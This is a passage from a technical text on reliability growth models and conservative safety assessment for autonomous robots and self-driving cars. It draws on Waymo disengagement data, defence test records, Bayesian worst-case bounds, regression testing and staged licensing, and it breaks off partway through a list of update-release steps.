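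Suppose the engineers retrain version 1 on winter photographs, and trunk collisions fall by 80%, from 60 to 12 per 1,000 hours. A projection would lower the total from 100 to 52. But the new model is worse at glass doors, where collisions rise from 8 to 20, and it has started to miss low bollards, which adds 6 collisions. Corners and the timing bug still cause 30 and 2, so the actual total is 70. The effectiveness of 0.8 was correct for trunks, but the net reduction of 30 collisions is what an effectiveness of 0.5 would have produced without the side effects.

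The software models run into the same problem in different ways:

- Goel–Okumoto's pool of faults no longer has a fixed size. On the robot's record the model puts about 1.5 failures still to come, ever, but retraining can refill the pool overnight.
- Musa–Okumoto needs every repair to cut the failure rate by a similar proportion, about 24% on the robot's record. One retraining may repair twenty faults or make the robot worse, and the model has no place for a release that raises the rate.
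- Littlewood–Verrall comes closest, because it accepts bad repairs. It still assumes that successive repairs follow a steady pattern, which a change of network design or training data could break.
- The power law assumes nothing about faults, but it does assume a smooth trend. A retraining that changes many behaviours at once is exactly the kind of jump it fits badly.

Engineers can reduce the problem by measuring how each retraining affects all kinds of failure, including those it was not meant to change. They also need test cases kept out of the training data. If they rerun only the winter collisions used to train the new model, they will measure how well it learned those scenes and probably overestimate the improvement. If the failure rate shifts sharply, they should start a new curve.

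### Growth curves for autonomy

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends performance growth curves for autonomous systems. Testers choose measures such as major failures, minor failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions, and plot them over time as they would reliability. They then use statistical models to assess whether the system is improving, when it might reach a suitable level, and whether it is lagging and needs more work. The guidebook also suggests using the curves to spot recurring failures that an adversary could exploit and to track how well the system works with people.

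Incorrect decisions are the most interesting addition, because a system can make many of them without an accident. They are also the hardest to count, because counting them requires a reliable way to judge whether each decision was good. The natural measure of exposure for them is the number of decisions rather than hours.

The guidebook gives general advice on fitting, which is to set goals early, use a suitable model, manage repairs actively and make sure the data are good enough. It warns that poor estimates or violated assumptions can make the results unreliable, that most models ignore changes in the environment, and that simple models may not suit complex systems. It does not name a model, work through an example or say what to do about retraining, so a test team could follow all of its advice and still choose any of the three curves in the robot's table.

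In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, Perrone (2024), the founder of a robotics company, adapts Crow-AMSAA to estimate how many miles self-driving cars need before their fatality rate falls to one per 100 million miles. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth slope. With a slope of 0.5, it is 4 trillion miles. With a slope of 0.3, it is about 10²¹, or 250 million times as many. Both slopes lie within the range that NIST considers normal, and both fit the robot's ten collisions. The calculation also assumes a starting failure rate, which is apparently a poor fit for Waymo's driverless fleet. Based on its few serious crashes, that fleet's fatality rate is already somewhere near the target.

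## Checking whether growth forecasts come true

Three growth curves fit the delivery robot's ten collisions about equally well, but their forecasts for the next 1,000 hours differed by more than a factor of three. A good fit is not enough to show which curve to trust, because engineers choose each curve's parameters to match the data they already have. For this reason, the National Research Council considers extrapolation a more severe test of a growth model than interpolation.

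### Forecast, wait, score, repeat

To find out how well a model forecasts, engineers have to make it forecast many times:

1. After a failure, fit the model to the data up to that point and nothing later.
2. Write down how likely the next failure is to come within 10 hours, within 20 hours, and so on.
3. Wait for the failure.
4. Look up the probability that the forecast gave to a gap no longer than the actual one. Then add the failure to the data and start again.

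Engineers can also check forecasts against an old log, provided each forecast uses only entries from before the period it predicts. This is weaker evidence than checking forecasts made in advance, because people who know how the log ends may pick a model that fits it.

The power law fitted the robot's full record almost perfectly. The table shows how it would have forecast each of the last five collisions, using the same formulas as before but ending the observation period at the previous collision.

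| Forecast made after | Median forecast for the next gap | Actual gap | Forecast probability of a gap no longer than the actual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision 5 | 36 hours | 110 hours | 0.87 |
| Collision 6 | 53 hours | 120 hours | 0.78 |
| Collision 7 | 67 hours | 160 hours | 0.80 |
| Collision 8 | 86 hours | 180 hours | 0.76 |
| Collision 9 | 103 hours | 190 hours | 0.71 |

All five gaps were about two or three times as long as their median forecasts. If the stated probabilities were right, all five would exceed the median only one time in 32. These errors are not visible in the final fit because each unexpectedly long gap changed the next estimate. The exponent β fell from 0.75 after five collisions to 0.56 on the full record, so the final curve passes close to collisions that the earlier curves predicted badly.

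### Are the stated probabilities right on average?

Statisticians call the numbers in the last column u-values. A u-plot shows, for every probability *x*, what fraction of the u-values are no greater than *x*. If the forecasts are right on average, a tenth of the u-values fall below 0.1 and half fall below 0.5, so the plot follows the diagonal. A plot above the diagonal means failures came sooner than forecast and the model was too optimistic, while a plot below it means the model was too pessimistic. The robot's plot stays at zero until 0.71, then climbs to 1 by 0.87, so its forecasts were very pessimistic.

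Small departures from the diagonal mean little unless there are many forecasts. Even with thirty correct forecasts, the plot will be at least 0.24 away from the diagonal by chance one time in twenty. The plot can also stay close to the diagonal because errors cancel out. For example, a model might look well calibrated if its first fifty forecasts were too optimistic and its next fifty too pessimistic.

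### Which model forecasts better?

The prequential likelihood ratio compares two models one forecast at a time. After each failure, engineers take the probability density that each model had assigned to the actual time since the previous failure, which is roughly the chance it gave to a failure in that particular hour. They divide one model's density by the other's and multiply the ratio into a running product.

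A crude alternative to the power law treats the robot's failure rate as constant and uses the average of the last three gaps as the mean time between failures. After the ninth collision, that average was 153 hours. The next collision came after 190 hours. The rule had assigned a probability of 0.00189 to a collision in the hour around that time, and the power law had assigned 0.00180, so the ratio is 1.05. The rule was also slightly ahead on the four earlier forecasts, and the product of the five ratios is 1.37. This is very weak evidence for the rule, and it gives no reason to prefer the power law. If the product kept rising over hundreds of forecasts, the evidence for the rule would be convincing.

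The ratio only ranks the models, so both may be poor. The three-gap rule was also too pessimistic all five times, and its u-values were almost identical to the power law's.

### Correcting a consistent bias

When a model's forecasts are consistently too high or too low, engineers can use its past errors to adjust the next forecast. Recalibration does this by replacing each predicted probability with the frequency at which past forecasts of that probability came true.

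The median of the robot's five u-values is 0.78, so about half of the gaps between collisions have been longer than the 78th percentile of their power-law forecasts. After the tenth collision, the power law's median forecast for the next gap is 118 hours. The recalibrated median is the 78th percentile of that forecast, which is 265 hours.

That is longer than any gap so far, and five u-values are far too few to support such a large correction. Recalibration also assumes that the bias will continue. If the maker replaces the vision model and the bias changes, the correction could make the forecasts worse.

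### Fifty-one months of Waymo data

In a 2019 study, Zhao and colleagues applied these methods to Waymo's road tests. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their mileage and disengagements. Waymo's reports covered 51 months and 528 disengagements. The researchers used PETERS, a toolset of eight growth models, and published results for five: Goel–Okumoto, Duane, Musa–Okumoto, Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall. After each disengagement, the models forecast the median distance to the next one.

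The forecasts differed considerably. Goel–Okumoto's forecasts were more optimistic than the others, while those from Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall were more pessimistic. The u-plots showed that most of the models were biased in one direction and that Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated.

Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together. It made Musa–Okumoto slightly more pessimistic, so recalibrating a model that needs little correction can do some harm. By prequential ratio, four of the recalibrated models did about equally well after the 400th disengagement, and better than recalibrated Goel–Okumoto, which was still an optimistic outlier. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

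A horizon of 7,500 miles is very short for a fleet. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) reports that Waymo's cars drove about 2.7 million miles in California in the two years from December 2017, with 224 disengagements. At that pace, the fleet covers 7,500 miles in about two days. A constant disengagement rate over those two years would give a median of 8,400 miles between disengagements. The two periods overlap, so this is not an independent check, but it suggests that a simple constant-rate calculation would have given nearly the same answer.

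The data also limit what the study can show. Waymo reported monthly totals, but the models need the distance between one event and the next, so Zhao and colleagues placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's mileage. They repeated this to see how much the results depended on the placement. The 528 forecasts rest on 51 months of real counts, so they test how well the models followed changes from month to month, but not how the models would have performed during a real cluster, such as five disengagements in the two days after a bad update.

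### Later analyses of the California data

Since December 2017, California's reports have given the date of each disengagement. Hong and colleagues analysed two years of these data from four companies, adjusting for each vehicle's monthly mileage. They compared three standard growth curves. Gompertz fit best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI, and Musa–Okumoto for Zoox, though the top two curves were nearly tied for Waymo.

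On these curves, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's fell from 10 to about 0.1, but all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that had driven very little. Hong and colleagues judged the curves by how well they matched the same two years of data, so they described trends but did not test forecasts.

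Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed the data as monthly totals and reached a more cautious conclusion about Waymo. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements occurred independently around a smooth trend. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish its estimated improvement of 2% a month from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the change over two years runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. Cruise improved by 7% a month and Pony AI by 14%, and both trends remained distinguishable from zero after the adjustment. Zoox showed no improvement. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress.

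The usual growth models assume that events are independent around the curve. Data like Waymo's vary more than this assumption allows, so the models' forecast ranges will be too narrow even if the curve is right.

### The defence record

The US military has used growth models for much longer, but its systems often miss their reliability thresholds. Half of the 52 systems evaluated for Congress from 2006 to 2011 missed theirs. The National Research Council reports that all 52 still went into full-rate production, although the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judged 30% of them unsuitable.

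Many programmes may not have made growth forecasts, so these results do not show that such forecasts were wrong. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2008 that the practice of reliability growth had largely stopped over the previous 15 years. A fair test would compare forecasts with known dates against the reliability later achieved.

Closer attention to reliability did not guarantee success either. DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) describes the Army as the service most focused on reliability, but the Army's new equipment for infantry brigades fell far below the required reliability in user tests. Four of the six missiles fired by one system, a missile launcher, missed their targets, and two of those landed at least 14 kilometres short.

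### Why systems do worse in operational tests

A forecast can be right about the next development test and still be wrong about real use. The National Research Council presents a comparison of 44 Army systems from 1995 to 2004 that had both a development test and an operational test, close together in time and scored on the same measure. Its panel concludes that development tests often give optimistic estimates, and suggests four reasons:

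- Highly trained people operate the system, where ordinary users would later do so.
- Nobody plays the enemy or uses countermeasures.
- The operators often know what will happen next.
- Testers only simulate some of the system's functions, so problems where parts connect appear later.

Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the panel the example of a vehicle with a turret. In the development test, the vehicle stood still and drew power from the base, and the contractor's technicians operated it. In the operational test, soldiers drove it around on its own power. Turret problems made up 8% of the failure rate in the first test and 60.4% in the second. If everything else failed equally often in both tests, the turret failed more than 17 times as often in the operational test, and the vehicle's mean time between failures was 57% lower.

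Reweighting the development data to match the expected mix of missions raised the turret's share only to 23.9%. The development test had no data from a vehicle being driven, and reweighting could not supply it. Planners usually allow for some drop in reliability between development and the operational test. A typical planning curve that the panel reproduces has a goal of 90 hours between failures at the end of development and 81 hours in the operational test, a drop of 10%. The turret vehicle would have needed an allowance much larger than 10%.

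The panel recommends making development tests more like real use, for example by lending systems to ordinary units and not telling operators in advance what will happen. It also wants the Pentagon to build a database of past gaps so that analysts can estimate the likely drop for a new system. The delivery robot's maker has the same problem if its own engineers supervise every run on a quiet route. A good u-plot from that route shows only that the maker can forecast failures there.

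### What the 2015 panel concluded, and what came after

The National Research Council's panel found growth models reasonable for planning a test programme, when engineers have little other information, as long as the assumed growth is plausible for similar systems. It also accepted them for tracking current reliability if the models' assumptions hold.

The panel did not support using growth models to forecast reliability without comprehensive validation. It expected validation to show regularly that the models cannot predict "past the very near future". This was a prediction, but the panel had good reasons for it. The common models ignore test conditions and assume steady improvement, which a major new function can interrupt. Where the assumptions are in doubt, the panel recommended checking how much important decisions depend on the choice of model, and it advised against forecasting far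 ahead.

Freeman and Dickinson report in *Test and Evaluation for Reliability* that a 2015 review by the Institute for Defense Analyses found that only about half of the systems under Pentagon oversight met their reliability requirements. They add that the proportion has been consistent over time. The review came too early to judge the Army's policy of requiring growth curves for its largest programmes, because the Army introduced it only in 2011 and such programmes take many years.

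Freeman and Dickinson also warn that many operational tests are too short to demonstrate a reliability requirement with statistical confidence. Short tests are bad at exposing wrong forecasts, too. In one of their examples, a system fails five times in 723 hours, which gives an estimate of 145 hours between failures and an 80% confidence interval from 78 to 297. Forecasts of 100 hours and 250 hours would both be consistent with that result.

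### Which forecasts have earned trust

The best evidence is for recalibrated forecasts that predict frequent events no further ahead than the next one or so, but it comes mainly from one company's disengagements, whose positions within each month were simulated. Such forecasts are good enough for planning, where a mistake means some extra driving. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the California disengagement data for this purpose.

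A maker who wants to forecast a whole release ahead has to score forecasts made that far ahead. Suppose the robot has four collisions in its next 1,000 hours, close to the power law's forecast of 4.7. That result favours the power law over Goel–Okumoto by a factor of 5.7, but over Musa–Okumoto by only 1.4. Separating the power law from Musa–Okumoto would take several releases, and the robot would be changing during that time.

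Forecasts of serious accidents cannot yet be trusted in this way, because there are too few accidents to score them against. A useful u-plot requires at least about thirty forecasts. At Waymo's disengagement rate, thirty disengagements take about 360,000 miles, or roughly three months of its California driving in 2017 to 2019. At the crash rates of its driverless fleet, thirty injury crashes would take about 44 million miles, and thirty crashes with a serious injury or death would take about 2.7 billion miles.

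A good forecasting record is also weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate for the first miles after an update. Zhao and colleagues point out that a change could greatly increase the failure rate and the model's forecast would not reflect it until the next failure. An update that made disengagements ten times as frequent would probably be detected within a few thousand miles of fleet driving, but if it made the most serious crashes ten times as frequent, the expected distance to the first one would still be about 9 million miles.

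## From past versions to a claim about the current one

An operator most needs a good forecast just after an update, but a growth model's forecast cannot reflect a bad update until the next failure, and even then it changes slowly. Fitted to the delivery robot's ten collisions, the power law gave a current mean time between failures of 179 hours. Suppose the maker installs a retrained vision model that cuts the true mean to 18 hours, and collisions then happen every 18 hours. After the first one, the estimate falls only to 152 hours. After five collisions in 90 hours, it is still 92 hours, about five times the true value, because most of the driving data in the fit comes from older versions.

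Zhao and colleagues would accept a trend as safety evidence if someone could show that every update makes dangerous failures rarer. Nobody has yet found a way to show this, and Zhao and colleagues suspect it may be impossible. The alternative is a weaker claim that does not extrapolate the trend.

### A worst-case bound on the failure rate

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a limit on the failure rate from the number of faults alone. Suppose a system starts with *N* faults, each causing failures at its own constant rate λ, and engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault remains after *T* hours with probability e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is λe^(−λT).

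This contribution is small for a frequent fault, which the engineers have almost certainly removed, and also for a very rare one. It is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that, so for all of them together

expected failure rate after T hours ≤ N/(eT).

With 20 faults and 10,000 hours of driving, the limit is about 0.00074 failures per hour, or one failure every 1,360 hours. The calculation needs no failure data or growth curve.

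The bound is usually pessimistic because it is exact only when all faults have one particular failure rate, and real faults do not. Version 1 of the robot had four faults. If the engineers had removed each fault the first time it caused a collision, the expected failure rate after 600 hours would be 0.00067 per hour, nearly all of it from the timing bug. The bound is 0.00245 per hour, almost four times as high. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate a similar factor, 4.2, for faults whose rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude.

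They also compared the bound with real data. In an experiment on three programs with 31 faults between them, most of the times to failure were longer than the bound required, and a faulty repair caused the one that fell far short. A telephone switch in field use was sometimes more than ten times better than the bound, but its reliability dropped when operators installed it at new sites. These comparisons give the theory an advantage, because they based *N* on the faults that testing had already found (for the switch, one and a half times that number), while a maker has to estimate *N* before finding the faults.

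Bishop and Bloomfield's *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends the method to the probability of surviving a further period. Their *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* gives a less pessimistic bound for faults whose rates follow a log-normal distribution.

### What retraining does to the bound

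The bound assumes that use stays the same, that engineers find and remove a fault at its first failure, and that a repair affects nothing else. It can be adjusted for some violations of these assumptions. If a fault has to cause *d* failures before engineers identify it, the bound is *d* times as high. If a faulty repair introduces a new fault at time *T*c, that fault adds at most 1/(e(T − Tc)), which becomes negligible as the hours accumulate.

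Immediately after the repair, however, T − Tc is close to zero, so the formula puts no limit on the new fault. The bound therefore shares the growth curve's weakness just after a change.

Frequent updates make this weakness permanent. Suppose each version of the robot drives 200 hours, the first has 20 faults, and every later release introduces one new fault. After 50 versions and 10,000 hours, the bound is 0.0090 per hour, compared with 0.00074 if later releases introduced no faults. With the new faults, the bound is lowest at about version 20 and then rises slowly, even though the engineers remove every fault they find.

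It is also unclear what to count as a fault in a trained network. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in conventional code from its length, but a vision model's errors come from millions of numerical weights that retraining changes together. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that attempts to repair a learned system may make its failure rate fluctuate with no clear downward trend. The bound is reasonable for the robot's braking code, but for its vision model *N* would be little more than a guess.

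### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods can combine a short test of the new version with what an assessor already believes. The difficulty is that an ordinary calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less:

1. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as being 80% sure that the robot fails in at most 0.1% of runs.
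2. The analyst considers every prior distribution that agrees with this belief.
3. For each one, the analyst uses the test results to calculate the probability that the robot meets its requirement.
4. The assessor uses the lowest answer.

Nobody has to try all the distributions, because Zhao and colleagues proved that one with just two possible values always gives the lowest answer. If the requirement is a failure probability below 1% and the test produced no failures, the worst case puts the 80% at exactly 0.1%, the highest value the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1%, where a robot breaks the requirement but has the best possible chance of passing the test. Writing θ for the prior belief, ε for the goal it refers to and *p* for the requirement, the Bayesian confidence after *n* faultless runs is

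θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

After 100 faultless runs, this gives 91%. The earlier example of a maker with a good history gave 96% for the same test, but it assumed that an unacceptable robot would fail in 2% of runs. An assessor who cannot defend that assumption should use the lower figure.

The same formula gives the 69 million and 476 million fatality-free miles that Zhao and colleagues require for matching human drivers. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer starts at 9 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 2.1. An assessor who is 10% sure starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171. The requirement equals the classical 275 million miles when the prior belief is about 49%, so the Bayesian method requires less driving only when the assessor's prior belief is higher than that.

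This assessor can never claim that the cars are more than a hundred times safer, however far they drive without a fatality, because the stated belief is consistent with their being exactly that safe. Less demanding targets need far less evidence. An assessor who is 90% confident that a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles has been met needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to claim at most one failure in 1,000 miles with 95% confidence, while the classical test requires about 3,000.

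### Where the prior belief comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use the operating experience of earlier systems for this purpose in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*.

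A growth model could also supply the belief, but only if the claims it made with 99% confidence had been right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence levels. A check would take hundreds of forecasts, because a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong only about once in a hundred.

Any remaining doubt about a claim can affect the estimated risk more than the claim itself. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety case that claims a mishap probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission, with a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true probability is 10⁻². The overall probability is then about 10⁻³, ten thousand times the claimed value. Strigini recommends a backup claim that would hold even if the main argument failed. If other facts show that the probability is at worst 10⁻⁴, the overall figure drops to about 10⁻⁵. Such doubt is realistic,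 and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where pre-operation safety assessments were badly wrong.

### The cost of one fatality

Suppose the cars complete their 69 million miles, the assessor reaches 95% confidence, and then one car has a fatal crash. The company finds no design fault, blames bad luck and asks to continue with the same software. Returning to 95% confidence takes about 1.56 billion miles in total by Zhao and colleagues' formula. The 3,000-car commercial fleet from the earlier example would need more than five years to cover the extra distance.

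The crash requires so much extra driving because it changes the worst case. The assessor believes that the cars are probably at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, which allows for them being almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues set the limit at one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre or engine can always fail. A car that good would almost never have a fatal crash, so the crash counts most strongly against this possibility, and the worst case puts all 90% of the assessor's belief on it. If the assessor could defend the narrower belief that the cars are probably exactly a hundred times safer, the total driving required would be about 500 million miles. Most of the extra driving therefore comes, oddly, from allowing for the cars being almost perfect.

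### Claims about the next hundred runs

The worst-case prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) find this prior for claims about the probability that software will handle its next *m* demands without failing, whether or not it has failed before.

Suppose the assessor who is 80% sure that the robot fails in at most 0.1% of runs has just seen it complete 299 runs without a failure. For a claim about the next 100 runs, the worst-case prior assigns the remaining 20% of the probability to a failure rate of about 0.4%. A robot that fails in 1% of runs would probably have failed during the 299 runs, but one that fails in 0.4% has about a 30% chance of completing them without a failure and could still easily fail in the next 100. The worst-case probability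 of 100 more faultless runs is 88%. Reusing the prior from the previous claim gives 90%, which is slightly too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues found that such reuse always makes the result too optimistic.

All these calculations treat runs as independent. If the robot makes the same trip 299 times in one dry week, its successes partly repeat each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a system that falls slightly short of its target and whose runs all succeed or fail together. A long faultless record does very little to rule out such a system. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

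### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

An assessor usually knows more about the old version of a system than the new one, and has some reason to think the new one is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine how much confidence in the new version this justifies. One of their applications is a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system.

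Suppose engineers know that the old system fails on one demand in 1,000, and are 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The new system's worst-case expected failure probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.10, because there could be a 10% chance that it fails every time. Successful tests soon rule out a system that bad. If the engineers are instead 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, ten successful tests of the new one reduce this probability to 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104.

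The figure then stops falling, and no number of successful tests takes it below 0.001, because the engineers' beliefs don't imply that either system is better than that. If they can also defend a 50% chance that the old system had no faults, 10,000 successful tests reduce the figure to 0.000037.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about the old system's failure probability as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. This is because an improvement may turn a bad system that testing would have caught into a mediocre one that passes. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is 0.001. After 100,000 successful demands on the new system, this prior gives an expected failure probability of 0.000009, but the worst case is 0.000026, about three times as high.

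IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, avoids the problem by accepting past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) calls this too strict, since small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability. The paper discusses several reasons to believe that a new version is no worse than the old one. If the new version only fixes known bugs, the strength of that belief depends on how often similar fixes have made systems less reliable. If it adds an independent safety monitor, it should fail only where the old system and the monitor both fail, which is a much stronger reason. A better development method is weaker evidence about any particular version, because good methods sometimes produce bad systems.

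### How much the old version's exposure counts

In Zhao and colleagues' calculation, the old version has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, which is enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers, given the 90% prior belief. The number of miles the new version needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is certain, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles, and at 80%, about 170 million.

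The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles it would take to assess the new version from scratch, because that assessment would start from a 90% belief that the new version itself is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In this calculation, the assessor holds that belief only about the old version.

A longer record for the old version can even increase the testing the new one needs. The table applies Zhao and colleagues' formula to an assessor who is 90% sure that the old robot fails in at most 0.1% of runs and 95% sure that the new one is no worse. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the new robot fails in less than 1% of runs.

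| Faultless runs by the old version | Faultless runs the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 134 |
| 100 | 85 |
| 300 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 123 |
| 3,000 | 344 |

The first few hundred runs help because they make it less likely that both versions are bad. After 3,000 faultless runs, though, the old version looks nearly perfect. The assessor has not said how likely the new version is to be bad in that case, so in the worst case the entire 5% doubt falls on the possibility that a nearly perfect old version was followed by an unacceptable new one.

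After a result like this, the assessor should state the belief about the change more precisely. Salako and colleagues try several versions of this belief, such as assuming that the chance of an improvement is the same however good the old system was. For their cars, with 95% confidence in the change, an old record of between 460 and 530 million miles gives the best result under three of these versions. Under every version they examine, lengthening the old record eventually makes the result less favourable. They warn assessors not to pick whichever version gives the most favourable answer.

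A growth record can help justify the 95%. By the rule used earlier for a run of clean repairs, reaching 95% takes 18 updates in a row that were no worse than their predecessors. Reaching 99% takes 98, or nearly six years at one release every three weeks. The maker also has to know that each update was no worse, which is easy to check for late detections but almost impossible for serious injuries.

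### How far past safe operation reaches

Bishop and colleagues consider a more modest claim, that a system will have no mishap for a limited further period. They start from the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and assume the worst case for everything else. The result is a confidence horizon, the amount of further operation that the assessor can expect, at a chosen level of confidence, to be free of mishaps. It is proportional to the amount of mishap-free operation so far.

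| Further operation, compared with the past | Prior probability of no dangerous fault needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 10 times as much | 93% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

If the robot has driven 500 hours without a mishap, an assessor who was 82% sure at the start that it had no dangerous fault can be 95% confident that it will drive another 500 hours without one. To be equally confident about the next 50,000 hours, the assessor would need to have been almost 95% sure at the start, so the past driving adds very little.

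Hours logged before an update normally don't count as evidence for the new version. Bishop and colleagues would count them in full if the maker convincingly shows that the update did not reduce safety. Their argument relies on a substantial chance that the system has no dangerous faults, so they accept that a single mishap invalidates it. Such a chance is plausible for a simple emergency brake in a controlled setting, but not for a vision model on a public street.

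### Evidence that can carry over

Regression tests, which rerun old situations on a new version, address the change directly. Let *r* be the probability that the new robot fails on a delivery the old one would have completed. Every failure of the new robot is either one that the old robot would also have had or a new one, so

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + r.

If testers rerun 2,995 deliveries drawn at random from the log and find no new failures, they can claim at 95% classical confidence that *r* is below 0.001. This bound is very useful for a target of 1% but useless for one in a million. The claim also depends on a realistic simulator, because the new robot may take a different path from the recorded one, and people and cars would then react differently.

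A safety subsystem's success rate can change even when the subsystem doesn't, because it depends on the rest of the robot. Suppose the emergency brake prevents 99% of collisions with ordinary objects but only half of those with glass doors, which the laser scanner detects poorly. The old planner heads for an object 100 times per 1,000 hours, including twice towards a glass door, and the robot has about two collisions. A new planner heads for an object only 40 times, but ten of those are towards glass doors. The robot now has about five collisions per 1,000 hours, although the brake is the same and the planner makes fewer mistakes. Bishop and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. Properties that don't depend on the planner carry over better to new versions. If a separate circuit limits the robot to walking pace,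 it will still do so after any software update that leaves the circuit alone.

Engineers can save the most testing by limiting what each update changes. If they correct the map of one street and can show that nothing else uses that part of the map, earlier driving on all the other streets still counts as evidence for the new version. Retraining can change behavior anywhere, but engineers can measure its effects by running both versions on the same logged deliveries and counting the deliveries where the new version brakes or steers differently enough to matter.

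Suppose that happens in 2% of deliveries. Testers then judge 59 of the affected deliveries and find no failures, which shows at 95% classical confidence that the new robot fails in less than 5% of them. Since 5% of 2% is 0.1%, *r* is again below 0.001. A program must search about 3,000 logged deliveries to find the 59, but people judge only those 59. The saving depends on a definition of "differently" strict enough that the deliveries left out end the same way. The saving disappears when a maker replaces the whole model, as happens with language-model agents, because almost any decision may then change.

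## Continuing the record after deployment

Regression tests cover situations that earlier versions have encountered, so an operator cannot be sure how a new version will handle other situations. Staged licensing limits the harm from unexpected failures. An authority permits a narrow set of tasks and conditions, collects evidence from real use, and then widens the permission or withdraws it.

### Licensing in stages

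Tate and colleagues compare this with driving licences. A licence covers certain vehicles and purposes, and anyone who wants to drive a bus needs a different one. It shows that an authority has seen enough evidence for the purpose, such as a road test and a clean driving record, but doesn't prove that the holder will drive well.

The main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. Testing shows that high winds push it off course and make its speed estimates inaccurate, so it may hit trees, buildings or utility poles. The authority could first license it for light winds over flat ground, then for either stronger winds or obstacles but not both, and finally for general use. The middle stage matters because the two difficulties combine. The drone can safely drift two metres in a strong wind over a field, or pass trees with a metre to spare in still air, but it may crash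 if it drifts that far while passing that close.

The operator can start flying as soon as the first licence is useful on its own. However, a thousand hours over flat ground provide almost no evidence about how the system flies near trees. Before widening the licence, the authority needs tests in the new conditions as well as a good record in the old ones.

The comparison with learner drivers has limits. *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* reports that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan gave a mixed answer on graduated licences for driverless cars. A teenager improves by driving in easy conditions, but frozen software does not, so only the engineers and the authority learn from its driving. A bad update can also affect a whole fleet overnight, whereas a learner's bad habit affects one car.

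*Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, from San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA), proposes five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service, with limits on fleet size, area, hours and weather. Operators would advance by meeting standards for collisions, unplanned stops, obstruction of emergency crews, disengagements and vehicle retrievals. Small fleets would take a long time to meet the collision standard. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would average about one injury crash a year at Waymo's published rate, and about seven at the human rate Waymo uses for comparison.

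Operators sometimes restrict what their own systems may do. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites. It found no incidents in Phoenix linked to freeway construction in the federal data. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, states that Waymo made the repair between 16 and 29 June by updating every vehicle capable of driverless operation. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and to give them more remote help if they entered one.

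### Releasing an update

An update needs a small licensing process of its own:

1. Run the regression tests and compare the new version with the old one on logged situations.
2. Write down what the release will measure and which results will trigger a rollback to the old version.
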